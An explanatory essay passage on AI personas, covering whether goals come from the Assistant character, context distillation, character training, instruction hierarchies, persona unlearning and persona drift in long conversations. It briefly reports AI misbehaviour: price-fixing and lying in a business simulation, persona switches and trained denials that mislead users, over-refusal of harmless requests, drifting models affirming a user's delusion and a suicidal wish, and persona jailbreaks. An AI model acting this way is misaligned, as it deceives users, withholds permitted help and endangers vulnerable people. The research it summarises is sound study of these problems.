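In a simulation that required it to maximise a business's profit, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Researchers disagree about where such goal-directed behaviour comes from. If it comes entirely from the Assistant character, developers can deal with it by changing that character. If the model also has goals of its own, a well-meaning character is less reassuring, because the model could depart from it.

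People who think the persona explains all of a chat model's behavior point to its training. A base model can already portray people who make plans and pursue them. The training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly be speaking, so adapting one of those characters is probably easier for the model than developing separate goals. Tuned models also behave much like base models outside the chat format. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", with no template, Claude Opus 4.6 continued them as part of a data file. A model with its own goals might have used the opportunity to pursue them.

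Training can also produce goal-directed behaviour without a character. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human games to imitate. Small language models trained on hard chess puzzles also seem to have gained new abilities rather than revealed ones they already had. As developers do more of this kind of training, what models learned from human text may matter less.

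A coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues provides evidence against a purely predictive model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offered two tasks and ended just before the result of the flip. Heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favoured the more pleasant task across 50 versions of the test, while its base model usually gave each outcome about an even chance. The Assistant's preferences had therefore influenced text written in the user's voice.

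This could mean that the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, that the Assistant's traits carry over to other speakers, or that the model has learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Only the first explanation would give the model preferences of its own, and the experiment can't distinguish between the three.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training adds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. Either way, the model misleads the user, but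 in the second case no character has lied, so studying the characters' honesty would not reveal the problem.

If a single agent with its own goals were behind every persona, one might expect some of its preferences to persist when the persona changes. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common core of preferences across their personas and found no clear sign of one. This is some evidence against a strong version of the hidden-agent view, but they studied choices between ordinary and harmful tasks, mostly under prompted personas. They would have missed an agent that cared about something else or whose preferences matched the current character's.

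Marks and colleagues say their theory seemed to predict behaviour at least as well as before during 2025, when developers greatly increased the amount of training after the base stage. They base this on impression rather than measurement, and they think the theory could plausibly become much less useful as training continues to grow.

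## How training builds the prompted persona into the model

Anthropic's fourteen sample conversations had to accompany every request and left little room in the context for anything else. Askell and colleagues therefore looked for a way to keep the conversations' effect without including them each time.

### Context distillation

Training a model on the text of a prompt, the obvious way to build the prompt in, has a different effect from putting the prompt in the context. Askell and colleagues show the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model that has trained on the list and starts with an empty context does not give 64 a high probability as the first number, though it soon picks up the pattern if the text begins to count.

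Training a model on a prompt C changes P(X), the probabilities it assigns to text in general, and makes text like the prompt more likely. Prompting the model with C instead produces text from P(X | C), the probabilities of what follows the prompt. If the garden trained a model on Wren's prompt, the model would get better at writing descriptions of Wren, but the garden wants the replies that follow the description.

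*Context distillation* trains the model on what follows the prompt. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, which stays the same throughout, and X is text from a large collection. The original model, p₀, reads the prompt before the text. The model in training, p_θ, has weights θ and reads the text alone. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

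KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) × log [p(x) / q(x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Reducing it brings the unprompted model's predictions closer to the prompted model's.

Askell and colleagues put the fourteen conversations in front of many pieces of text. Half were ordinary training text, and half were questions from the website Stack Exchange, with the label "Assistant:" before each answer. At every token, they recorded the largest model's 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. They then trained models of all seven sizes to match those probabilities without the prompt, so the smaller models learned from a more capable model as well as from the prompt.

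Distillation lowered toxicity about as much as the prompt did. It also beat plain training on the prompt in a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, though most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers put two short conversations in front of each question. The paid workers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation lost something. Cutting the prompt to a single conversation caused a loss of about the same size.

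In the original distillation method, the student model learns from text that someone else wrote, so it gets no practice in continuing its own sentences. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead have the student model write a reply without the prompt. A teacher model that has the prompt then assigns probabilities for each token of that reply.

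They also reverse the divergence, putting the student's distribution first. Suppose the prompted Wren recommends the café's scones half the time and its soup the other half, while a student model always recommends the scones. The original loss would be infinite, because the student gives the soup no probability. The reversed loss would be only log 2, or about 0.7, because the student never recommends anything the teacher wouldn't. A persona distilled this way could therefore be narrower than the prompted one.

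Ye and colleagues tested prompts written for particular tasks. On medical exam questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.4% with no prompt and 66.4% with the prompt. It scored 71.0% after the older form of distillation and 76.3% after the new one. The distilled models were also trained on other questions from the same collection, which may be why they did better than the prompted model they were trained to imitate.

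A trained-in prompt and a prompt in the context can interfere with each other. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts and hints into models and then put the same text back in the context. Accuracy fell noticeably in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, and the text caused models to get questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. The training loss had controlled only how the model behaved without the prompt. Adding a penalty for answering differently with and without the prompt reduced these errors by 7.2 percentage points on average. The tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether a distilled Wren would become a caricature if the garden also left the old description in the prompt.

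### The Assistant as the default

Most tuning starts from conversations rather than a finished prompt. Developers collect dialogues in which the assistant replies the way they want, and train the model to predict those replies. People or other models then compare pairs of new replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The writers and judges usually follow guidelines, but these don't have to appear in the model's context. After enough training on polite, informative answers that follow the assistant header, the model gives such answers even without a prompt describing the assistant. On the persona selection account, each answer is also evidence about who the Assistant is.

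The default character differs between companies' models. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to tell three small tuned models to adopt whichever of two traits they preferred, such as pedantic or supportive, without revealing which. A judge model then inferred the chosen trait from each reply. From 25,000 replies, the researchers rated about 150 traits using Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Qwen 2.5 7B tended to be methodical and formal, Llama 3.1 8B was more colloquial, and Gemma 3 4B was enthusiastic and excitable, though its top trait was "anxious". The average correlation between the models' rankings was only 0.44, although all three are helpful assistants.

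### Character training and prompting compared

Companies also train models to have particular traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. This is called *character training*, and companies have not published their full methods. Maiya and colleagues built an open version and used it to give each of the three models eleven personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one.

They began by writing a *constitution* for each persona, about ten statements in the first person. The humorous persona, for example, declares that it is not afraid to tease gently. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution in its system prompt and answered a set of questions in character. The student answered the same questions with no such instructions. Training then taught the student to prefer the teacher's reply, a⁺, to its own, a⁻, using a loss whose main part is

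−log σ( β × [ log (π(a⁺) / π₀(a⁺)) − log (π(a⁻) / π₀(a⁻)) ] )

π is the student in training, and π₀ is the same model before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, scales the difference. The loss falls as the teacher's reply becomes more likely than it was before training and the student's own reply becomes less likely. The student never receives the constitution, so the probabilities are conditioned only on the user's message.

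In the second stage, the student wrote its own training text. It produced 10,000 pieces about itself, such as biographies and reflections on its values, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. In one biography, the relaxed version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Training on this material added details that were not in the constitution.

To compare training with prompting, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then predicted the persona from each reply. Models given the persona only in a system prompt often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants, while the trained models mostly stayed in character. Steering preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

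The table gives two further results. For the first two rows, a judge model chose the more coherent of two replies. For the last two, the original model gave an ordinary answer, the user asked to hear more, and the trained model had to continue in character. The classifier's maximum score in this test is 1.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reply judged more coherent than prompted reply | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
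| Trained reply judged more coherent than steered reply | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| In character after an ordinary answer, first stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after an ordinary answer, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The instruction to drop role-play favors character training. A model with a prompted persona can obey it by becoming the Assistant again, but a trained model has no other persona to return to because the trained one is its default. The test shows that training changed the default, which was the researchers' aim, but it is weaker evidence that prompted personas collapse in normal use. The coherence judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the model that had taught the trained versions how to write.

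Maiya and colleagues conclude that the training does little harm to general ability, except in the malicious persona, whose constitution includes instructions to mislead people. Their results are a little more mixed. With the loving persona, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, while its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by more than ten points.

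### Training the model to rank system text above user text

A trained default doesn't determine what the model should do when a visitor contradicts Wren's description. The model receives the system prompt and the visitor's message as one sequence of tokens, and the markers between them affect which one it follows only because of training.

In the OpenAI paper *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from strangers. Their influential method trains models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and the results of tools such as web searches. A model should follow a lower-priority instruction only if it is consistent with the higher ones. If the system prompt describes a car salesman, the model should agree to speak Spanish, but it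 should not become a gardening helper if the user says it is one.

The researchers generated two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if the lower-level instruction were absent, or to refuse if that was impossible. The researchers made some of these examples by context distillation. They used a temporary system message to tell the model to treat any instructions in a text as part of the text, then trained it on its successful answers with that message removed.

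After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system prompt improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training included no jailbreaks. It also refused or ignored some harmless requests. Training a model to behave as though text were absent can also teach it to deny that the text exists. In one training example, a user asks what the very first message of the chat contained, and the model learns to reply that this *is* the first message.

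OpenAI's current rules for its open models rank the five Harmony roles similarly. When instructions conflict, system text takes priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to train models to follow five levels, with the heaviest penalties for the most serious violations. According to the paper, no published training method had gone beyond three or four levels.

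The results of such training are uneven. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, took the system prompt of a real adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules, each requiring certain words in a certain situation. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number grew, even though the rules didn't conflict and nobody was trying to trick the models. Small error rates add up quickly when a prompt has many rules. If a model follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of five rules 59% of the time and all of twenty only 12%. The real prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained about five rules on average.

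Some of those prompts describe characters, such as Carlos the Duck, who lives in Baltimore's harbour and may answer only with quacks and descriptions of what he does. To create training data, the researchers had Claude write messages that suited the rules, such as asking Carlos his name, and messages that conflicted with them, such as ordering him to speak English. Training on realistic data like this considerably improved how well models followed the rules, but they still didn't follow them reliably. The models the researchers tested are well over a year old, and newer ones may be able to follow longer lists of rules.

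Mu and colleagues counted only rules that a reply clearly follows or breaks. They counted an instruction to quack, for example, but not one to be humorous, and they discarded simple role-play prompts that had no such rules. Their results are therefore better evidence of whether Wren would obey a ban on recommending plants as food than of whether Wren would stay dry and patient with a visitor who wanted it to play a pirate.

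### The prompt that is present during training

Text in the context can also change what a model learns from an example. Training on insecure code, mentioned in the previous section, made models malicious on unrelated subjects. The effect largely disappeared when users in the training examples gave a good reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security, even though the model's replies contained the same kind of code.

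Developers can use this deliberately. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Anthropic's shorter article on the persona selection model compares the difference this instruction makes to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

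Bayes' rule shows why this might work. To take invented numbers, suppose a malicious assistant would slip insecure code into half its answers and a helpful one would do so by accident in 1%. One insecure answer then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. But if the user asked for insecure code and both characters would supply it 90% of the time, the answer leaves the odds unchanged. A weakness of the method is that developers need to know which behaviour to ask for, because the instruction has to account for it.

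OpenAI had no such warning before ChatGPT began mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. The system prompt for Nerdy described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language, but the published passages mention no creatures.

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include this in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

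Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

During training, a reward signal scored how well replies suited the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal tended to favour the replies that mentioned them. The model received this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions increased under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

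OpenAI attributes the habit to a feedback loop. Rewards made the creatures more common in the model's output, some of that output was used in later training, and that training strengthened the habit. If the Nerdy prompt was missing from the stored replies, OpenAI was performing context distillation by accident, but its account doesn't cover this. The account also doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without the reward. The parallel rise is good evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, but it can't show how much came directly from the rewards and how much from the recycled text.

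OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Besides "goblin" and "gremlin", these words included "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

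When employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, they noticed the habit at once, and the company added a hidden instruction against it. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. It banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, the other listed creatures and animals in general unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI has since published a command that lets programmers remove the instruction.

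### What a prompt can still change

Claude's system prompts also appear to suppress trained habits. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines habits that models pick up from parts of their training data and apply in the wrong places. When Anthropic's published system prompts were included, these failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, but they didn't stop. The prompts may work because they describe the intended behaviour in detail, or simply because their length makes the habits less likely to appear.

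Prompts can also bring out bad characters in tuned models, as the earlier experiments with an evil persona showed. A company that runs its own model can filter such prompts, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to change the weights so that a chosen persona would be hard to bring out. Under their definition, a persona p is inaccessible if

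E_p(θ; c, x) ≤ ε

for every system prompt c that requests the persona and every question x that gives it a chance to appear. E_p is the average strength of the persona in the replies, and ε is a small tolerance. The model may still know what flattery is and be able to describe it, as long as it doesn't flatter when told to.

The experiments covered six models and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Each persona had a desirable counterpart, such as a respectful one for the impolite one, and the original model answered the same questions in both personas. Standard methods for making models forget facts did badly. One made a small Llama model much less likely to reproduce its old rude answers, but its new answers were almost as rude. Another seemed to remove most of the rudeness, but the replies were so garbled that the judge could assess only 19 of 250.

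The researchers' own method uses a persona vector v, calculated from the differences between the paired answers. For each question, it takes the model's internal activity h just before the reply and measures how far it points towards the persona, s = v · h. Training then reduces

max(0, s_target − s_counterpart + m) + λ × (1 − cosine similarity)

The first term pushes the score under the unwanted prompt below the score under the counterpart's prompt by a margin m. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the rest of the activity pointing in the same direction as the counterpart's, so that the model can still give a sensible answer. Both terms mattered in one test on Gemma, where the forgetting score was 18.3 with the first term alone, 14.9 with the second alone and 59.2 with both.

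The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where 100 means the judge saw no trace of the persona. For the fourth column, another model rewrote each request five times to try to elicit the persona, and the researchers kept the worst reply. The last column averages four tests of general ability, on which the original model scored 68.7.

| Persona | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Worst of five attempts | General ability after |
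|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 64.3 |

Rudeness remained absent through five turns of conversation and in four other languages. Sycophancy was harder to remove. Scores were just below 80 in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models even before anyone tried to elicit it, and five attempts were enough to bring some of it back. This may be because flattery is close to the agreeable manner that tuning encourages, whereas rudeness is easy to tell apart from it. Li and colleagues define success over every possible prompt, which no finite set of tests can confirm.

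## How long the persona lasts in a conversation

Most tests of a prompted persona use one or a few questions, but a visitor may talk to Wren for an hour. Over a long conversation, a model's replies can gradually move away from the character the prompt set up. Researchers call this *persona drift*.

### Why a persona fades

One reason is that the hidden prompt makes up a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows. Wren's hidden prompt has 108 words and makes up over 90% of the context when the visitor asks the first question. If each exchange adds 40 words, the prompt's share falls to about 21% after ten exchanges and 5% after fifty.

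The prompt's shrinking share of the conversation may not matter, since a model can find one relevant sentence in a long document. But each new reply is also evidence about which persona is speaking. Suppose the prompt describes Wren, a character who jokes in one reply out of five, while the default Assistant never jokes. Each reply without a joke then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is speaking by 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. If the Assistant's probability starts at 1%, twenty replies in a row without a joke raise it to 47%.

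Wren would rarely go twenty replies without a joke, though, and one joke would rule out the Assistant. If the model's predictions were perfectly Bayesian, its own replies would not make it less like Wren on average, because of the martingale property described earlier. A steady decline needs some other cause. The visitors' messages could cause it, since the model doesn't generate them. Someone who asks for ticket prices in clipped phrases is writing the way people write to an ordinary assistant. Or the model may give the prompt less weight as the conversation grows.

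### Attention decay

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how much weight a model gives its prompt in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of one model different system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might be told to reply in French, and the other to respond with lots of joy. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what the model does in London as a tourist, and had the model answer again. For the French prompt, a program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French.

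The researchers wrote 100 system prompts. Some described characters, while others set a language, a format or a fact to remember. Across 200 conversations, the tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters followed its own prompt less as the conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never received, presumably by picking up the partner's manner. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

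To explain this, Li and colleagues looked at attention. When a model produces a token, each attention head assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. The prompt's share at step t is

π(t) = Σᵢ αₜ,ᵢ

where the sum covers the tokens of the system prompt. In a smaller Llama 2 model, they found *attention decay*, a fall in this share over the conversation. In the attention head they illustrate, the share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. Dilution alone would have lowered it with every new word, including the model's own. The researchers suggest that the user's words take the model's internal activity in new directions, while its own words mostly stay within the range that the prompt established. Their proof covers only a simplified model.

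Attention to the prompt and obedience to it fell together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. The researchers therefore raised the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scaled down the other weights to match. With k at 0.5, a prompt that had 10% of the attention would get 32%. This method, called *split-softmax*, made the larger Llama 2 follow its instructions more steadily. That supports the idea that declining attention causes the drift, although extra attention to the prompt might help even if the drift has another cause.

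In *Stick to Your Role!*, Kovač and colleagues had models play characters, gave them a psychological questionnaire about values after conversations on different subjects, and checked whether the characters ranked in the same order on each value. If Gandalf cares more about tradition than another character does after one conversation, he should still do so after a different one. The models did poorly on this test, and did worse as conversations got longer. A character's values can therefore become unreliable even if the model still sounds like the character.

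### Back to the default

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested much longer conversations, using fixed questions instead of a second chatbot. They used seven models: small and large versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the conceited hunter Gaston, the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The system prompt described the character and told the model never to reveal that it was an AI.

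Every conversation had 102 rounds, which made it longer than 99.99% of the real conversations in a large public collection. In *persona-directed* conversations, the user asked interview questions, such as what the character's favourite book was. In *goal-oriented* conversations, the user made requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers ran each conversation twice, with the questions in a different order each time.

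A judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for knowledge of the character's background, style and staying in character. The researchers also cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first round to the end, and asked the same test questions after each cut.

| Measure | After interview questions | After practical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in character | Clearly worse only in the last rounds | Clearly worse from round 7, with no recovery |
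| Answers to questions about the character's life and expertise | Worse | Worse, to a similar degree |
| Answers to general requests | Improved until they matched the default | Improved, then declined |
| Refusals of harmful requests | More frequent | More frequent, but less so |
| Refusals of harmless requests | More frequent | Less frequent |

The characters lasted longer when people asked about them than when people asked about other things. A request for shortbread gives Gaston little reason to mention himself, and a good answer looks much like the one the Assistant would give. The difference remained when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens. The conversations also fit within the models' context windows. The longest took up 110,000 tokens in a model that accepts 262,000.

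Luz de Araujo and colleagues also ran every model without a persona. Over the conversation, the characters' scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from their expected values and towards the scores the model got without a persona. Not all measures can detect this kind of shift. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulated dialogues, converts answers to repeated test questions into vectors and calculates how far each is from the first answer. This detects change but doesn't show what the character is changing into.

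Their choice of words changed in the same way. At the start, a pattern-finding program could identify Gaston by words such as "Magnificent" and the default Assistant by phrases such as "As an AI". The characters' patterns then became rarer and the Assistant's more common. By the end, the program found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the characters from the Assistant. The models were returning to the Assistant persona rather than becoming random or incoherent.

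This made some replies safer. When a user asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible, Gemma, playing Lestat, initially described pressure points, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. The change would be harmful in other uses. For example, a tutor instructed to teach by asking questions might start giving answers, which would defeat the purpose even if they were correct.

Larger models stayed in character better, but even the largest slipped significantly. One of the researchers rated samples of the same conversations and nearly matched the judge's ratings of how well the characters held up. Their agreement on the general requests was only slightly better than chance, so that row of the table is the least certain. The simulated user asked a hundred unrelated questions without reacting to Gaston's boasting, which makes the test harsher than most real conversations.

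More recent models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Four judge models scored the visible symptoms from 0 to 54. Without attempts to correct the drift, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 14 student replies. Some of this decline may be normal in conversation, since a student who has already described losing her homework has little reason to mention it again. But the researchers left out personas with mild or no symptoms because earlier work had found that these hardly drifted, as one would expect if models return to their default.

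### The Assistant Axis

The default persona can also drift. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a way to measure this drift in the internal activity of three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as lawyer, gamer, ghost and hive. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 replies. Another model removed the replies that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the internal activity over the rest to get a vector for each role.

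They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors differs most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and hermits lay towards one end, and consultants, reviewers and analysts towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end, but was near the middle of the other main directions.

The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* more directly:

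v = average activity as the Assistant − average activity in the other roles

They obtained this direction from a contrast, much as earlier researchers had obtained persona vectors, but one side of the contrast covered the whole range of roles. The resulting axis was close to the main direction from the first analysis.

Steering a model along the axis changed how fully it took on a role. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, Alibaba. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. In base models, steering towards the Assistant end made the text more likely to describe helpful people such as therapists and consultants. This fits the persona selection account.

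### Where the Assistant drifts

Lu and colleagues studied how the Assistant changes in conversation by having other models play users in four kinds of discussion, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The three models under study had no system prompt. They stayed close to the Assistant's usual position when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

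The models moved furthest from their persona when users demanded that they reflect on their own workings or describe their experiences, asked them to write in a particular voice, or revealed emotional distress. In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen hedged at first, but later told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama claimed a special bond with a distressed user and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, missing the risk of suicide.

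Across the 275 roles, positions further from the Assistant were correlated with more harmful answers to the next question (0.39 to 0.52), and replies close to the Assistant were very rarely harmful. Distance alone doesn't make a character harmful, since a demon was more likely to give harmful answers than an angel, though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

The persona may not be quite as stable during coding as these results suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied 57 real coding-agent sessions at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. In one case, a model chose Python after the real session but said it had no preferences when the session was replaced with meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored how Assistant-like the replies were from 0 to 3, and on one session 17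 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly any.

The change was already present at the first point measured and did not grow, so this was not gradual fading. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect. In the comparison of 23 models, every model received a session in which Claude had written the assistant's part, so some may have picked up Claude's manner. The measured size of the effect also depends heavily on the judge. Over the full set of sessions, five judges combined put it at about 1% of the scale. Ding and colleagues found that models still identified themselves as AIs, and a developer may not mind if a coding assistant has a favourite language. Lu and colleagues measured models during coding questions, so a model could stay near the Assistant during that work and still be more outspoken when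 the subject changed.

### Why drift goes both ways

Gaston turned into the Assistant, while the Assistant turned into a mystic or a devoted companion. Much of the difference comes from what the user asked for. Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of the latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A request for instructions therefore tends to bring out the Assistant, whichever character was speaking before.

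In one of their conversations, for example, a user told Qwen to be a broker who helped with insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen further from the Assistant persona, while requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. After several explanations, the user asked how to get a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the attempts.

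In *Persistent Personas?*, the same test questions got different answers depending on the length of the conversation before them, so the latest message can't be the whole explanation. The Gaston persona eventually weakened even in interviews that kept inviting him to talk about himself. Training makes the Assistant likely from the start, so the model may return to it whenever the evidence for another character weakens. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a similar idea, that models talking without a human partner may settle into the character that training reinforced most.

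Wren would probably show the two tendencies with different visitors. Over an hour of questions about tickets and toilets, the model would increasingly respond as the ordinary Assistant. If a visitor sits in the palm house and writes about a bereavement, it might become a confidant who resembles neither Wren nor the Assistant.

### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to repeat the prompt. Leins and colleagues tried this with their simulated students over 1,200 conversations. At certain points they added a hidden message to the context for one reply, then removed it. In one version the message was the whole persona prompt, and in another it was a two-sentence reminder to follow that prompt. In a third, a separate model compared the student's recent symptoms with the earlier ones and wrote a short instruction about what had faded.

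Developers can also train against drift. The same paper cites Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who rewarded models for staying consistent over several turns. Lu and colleagues instead intervened in the model's activity with *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity at one layer, h · v is its position on the axis, and τ is the minimum. If v has length 1 and the minimum is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. The researchers set the minimum near the Assistant's average position and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

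| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | Drift 22–27% slower (Leins and colleagues) | Two sentences of context each time |
| Whole persona prompt again | Drift 35–38% slower (the same study) | The length of the prompt each time |
| Instruction about what has faded | Drift 87% slower (the same study) | Regular scoring and a second model |
| New conversation | Not measured in these studies | Everything the user has said so far |
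| Training for consistency | Over 55% less inconsistency (Abdulhai and colleagues) | A training run and access to the weights |
| Split-softmax | At least as steady as with repeated prompts, for the same loss of accuracy (Li and colleagues) | Access to the model's attention, and some accuracy on a knowledge exam |
| Activation capping | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to persona-based attacks (Lu and colleagues) | Access to the model's internal activity, and calibration for each model |

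The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Even the 87% is probably too favorable, because the second model wrote its instructions from the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to score the result. None of the prompts stopped the drift; symptoms held roughly steady across intervals with a reminder or a repeated prompt, then fell again. Sending a message only after the student had noticeably drifted worked no better overall than sending one on a fixed schedule, so a developer can skip the monitoring unless it also determines what the message contains.

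Repeating Wren's description would add only 40 words each time, but repeating Anthropic's fourteen conversations would add thousands. In the tests by Li and colleagues, repetition also lowered scores on the knowledge exam when applied more strongly, as did split-softmax and a method that exaggerates the prompt's effect on each token. When repetition and split-softmax lowered accuracy by similar amounts, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later.

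A short reminder can also restore the Assistant persona. When Ding and colleagues added an exchange of about 78 tokens, nearly all the models returned to an Assistant-like manner. But the exchange included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and some test questions were about preferences, so the reminder nearly supplied the answers to those questions.

Starting a new conversation restores the prompt's original share of the context. Microsoft limited the length of Bing's chats in 2023 after long sessions went wrong. Summarising the old conversation, which coding agents do automatically to save space, does not have the same effect. Across 169 such summaries, Ding and colleagues found almost no average change in how Assistant-like the models were.

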